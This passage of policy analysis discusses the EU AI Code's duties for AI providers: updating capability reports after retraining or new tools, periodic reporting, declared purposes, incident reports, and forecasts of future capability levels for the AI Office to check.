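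The duty to update particularly suits models that change after release. Under the Code, a company must revise its report when further training, new tools or more computing power at run time materially change what a model can do. If the company makes such a change itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the updated version. It must also normally send a new report on its most capable models at least every six months. A duty like this could have revealed the rise in GPT-4o's persuasiveness if the company had been required to test for persuasion. Companies that run models on their own computers could also update a model's declared purpose to reflect how customers use it. For example, a provider could no longer plausibly describe its writing assistant as a tool for writing if thousands of customers were using it to rank job applicants.

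These duties support one another, so a sensible regulator would require all of them for the most capable models. Narrow products would need only a declared purpose and incident reports. The open-ended search costs the most and could begin with models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors.

The Code also requires companies to estimate, for each risk, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of ability their models have reached. They must explain their reasoning and describe how their coming models may differ from current ones. This requirement would make declarations easier to judge. The AI Office receives the estimates unredacted and could compare them with the abilities that later appear. The public will see at most a summary, so the office would have to publish the results of that comparison itself.
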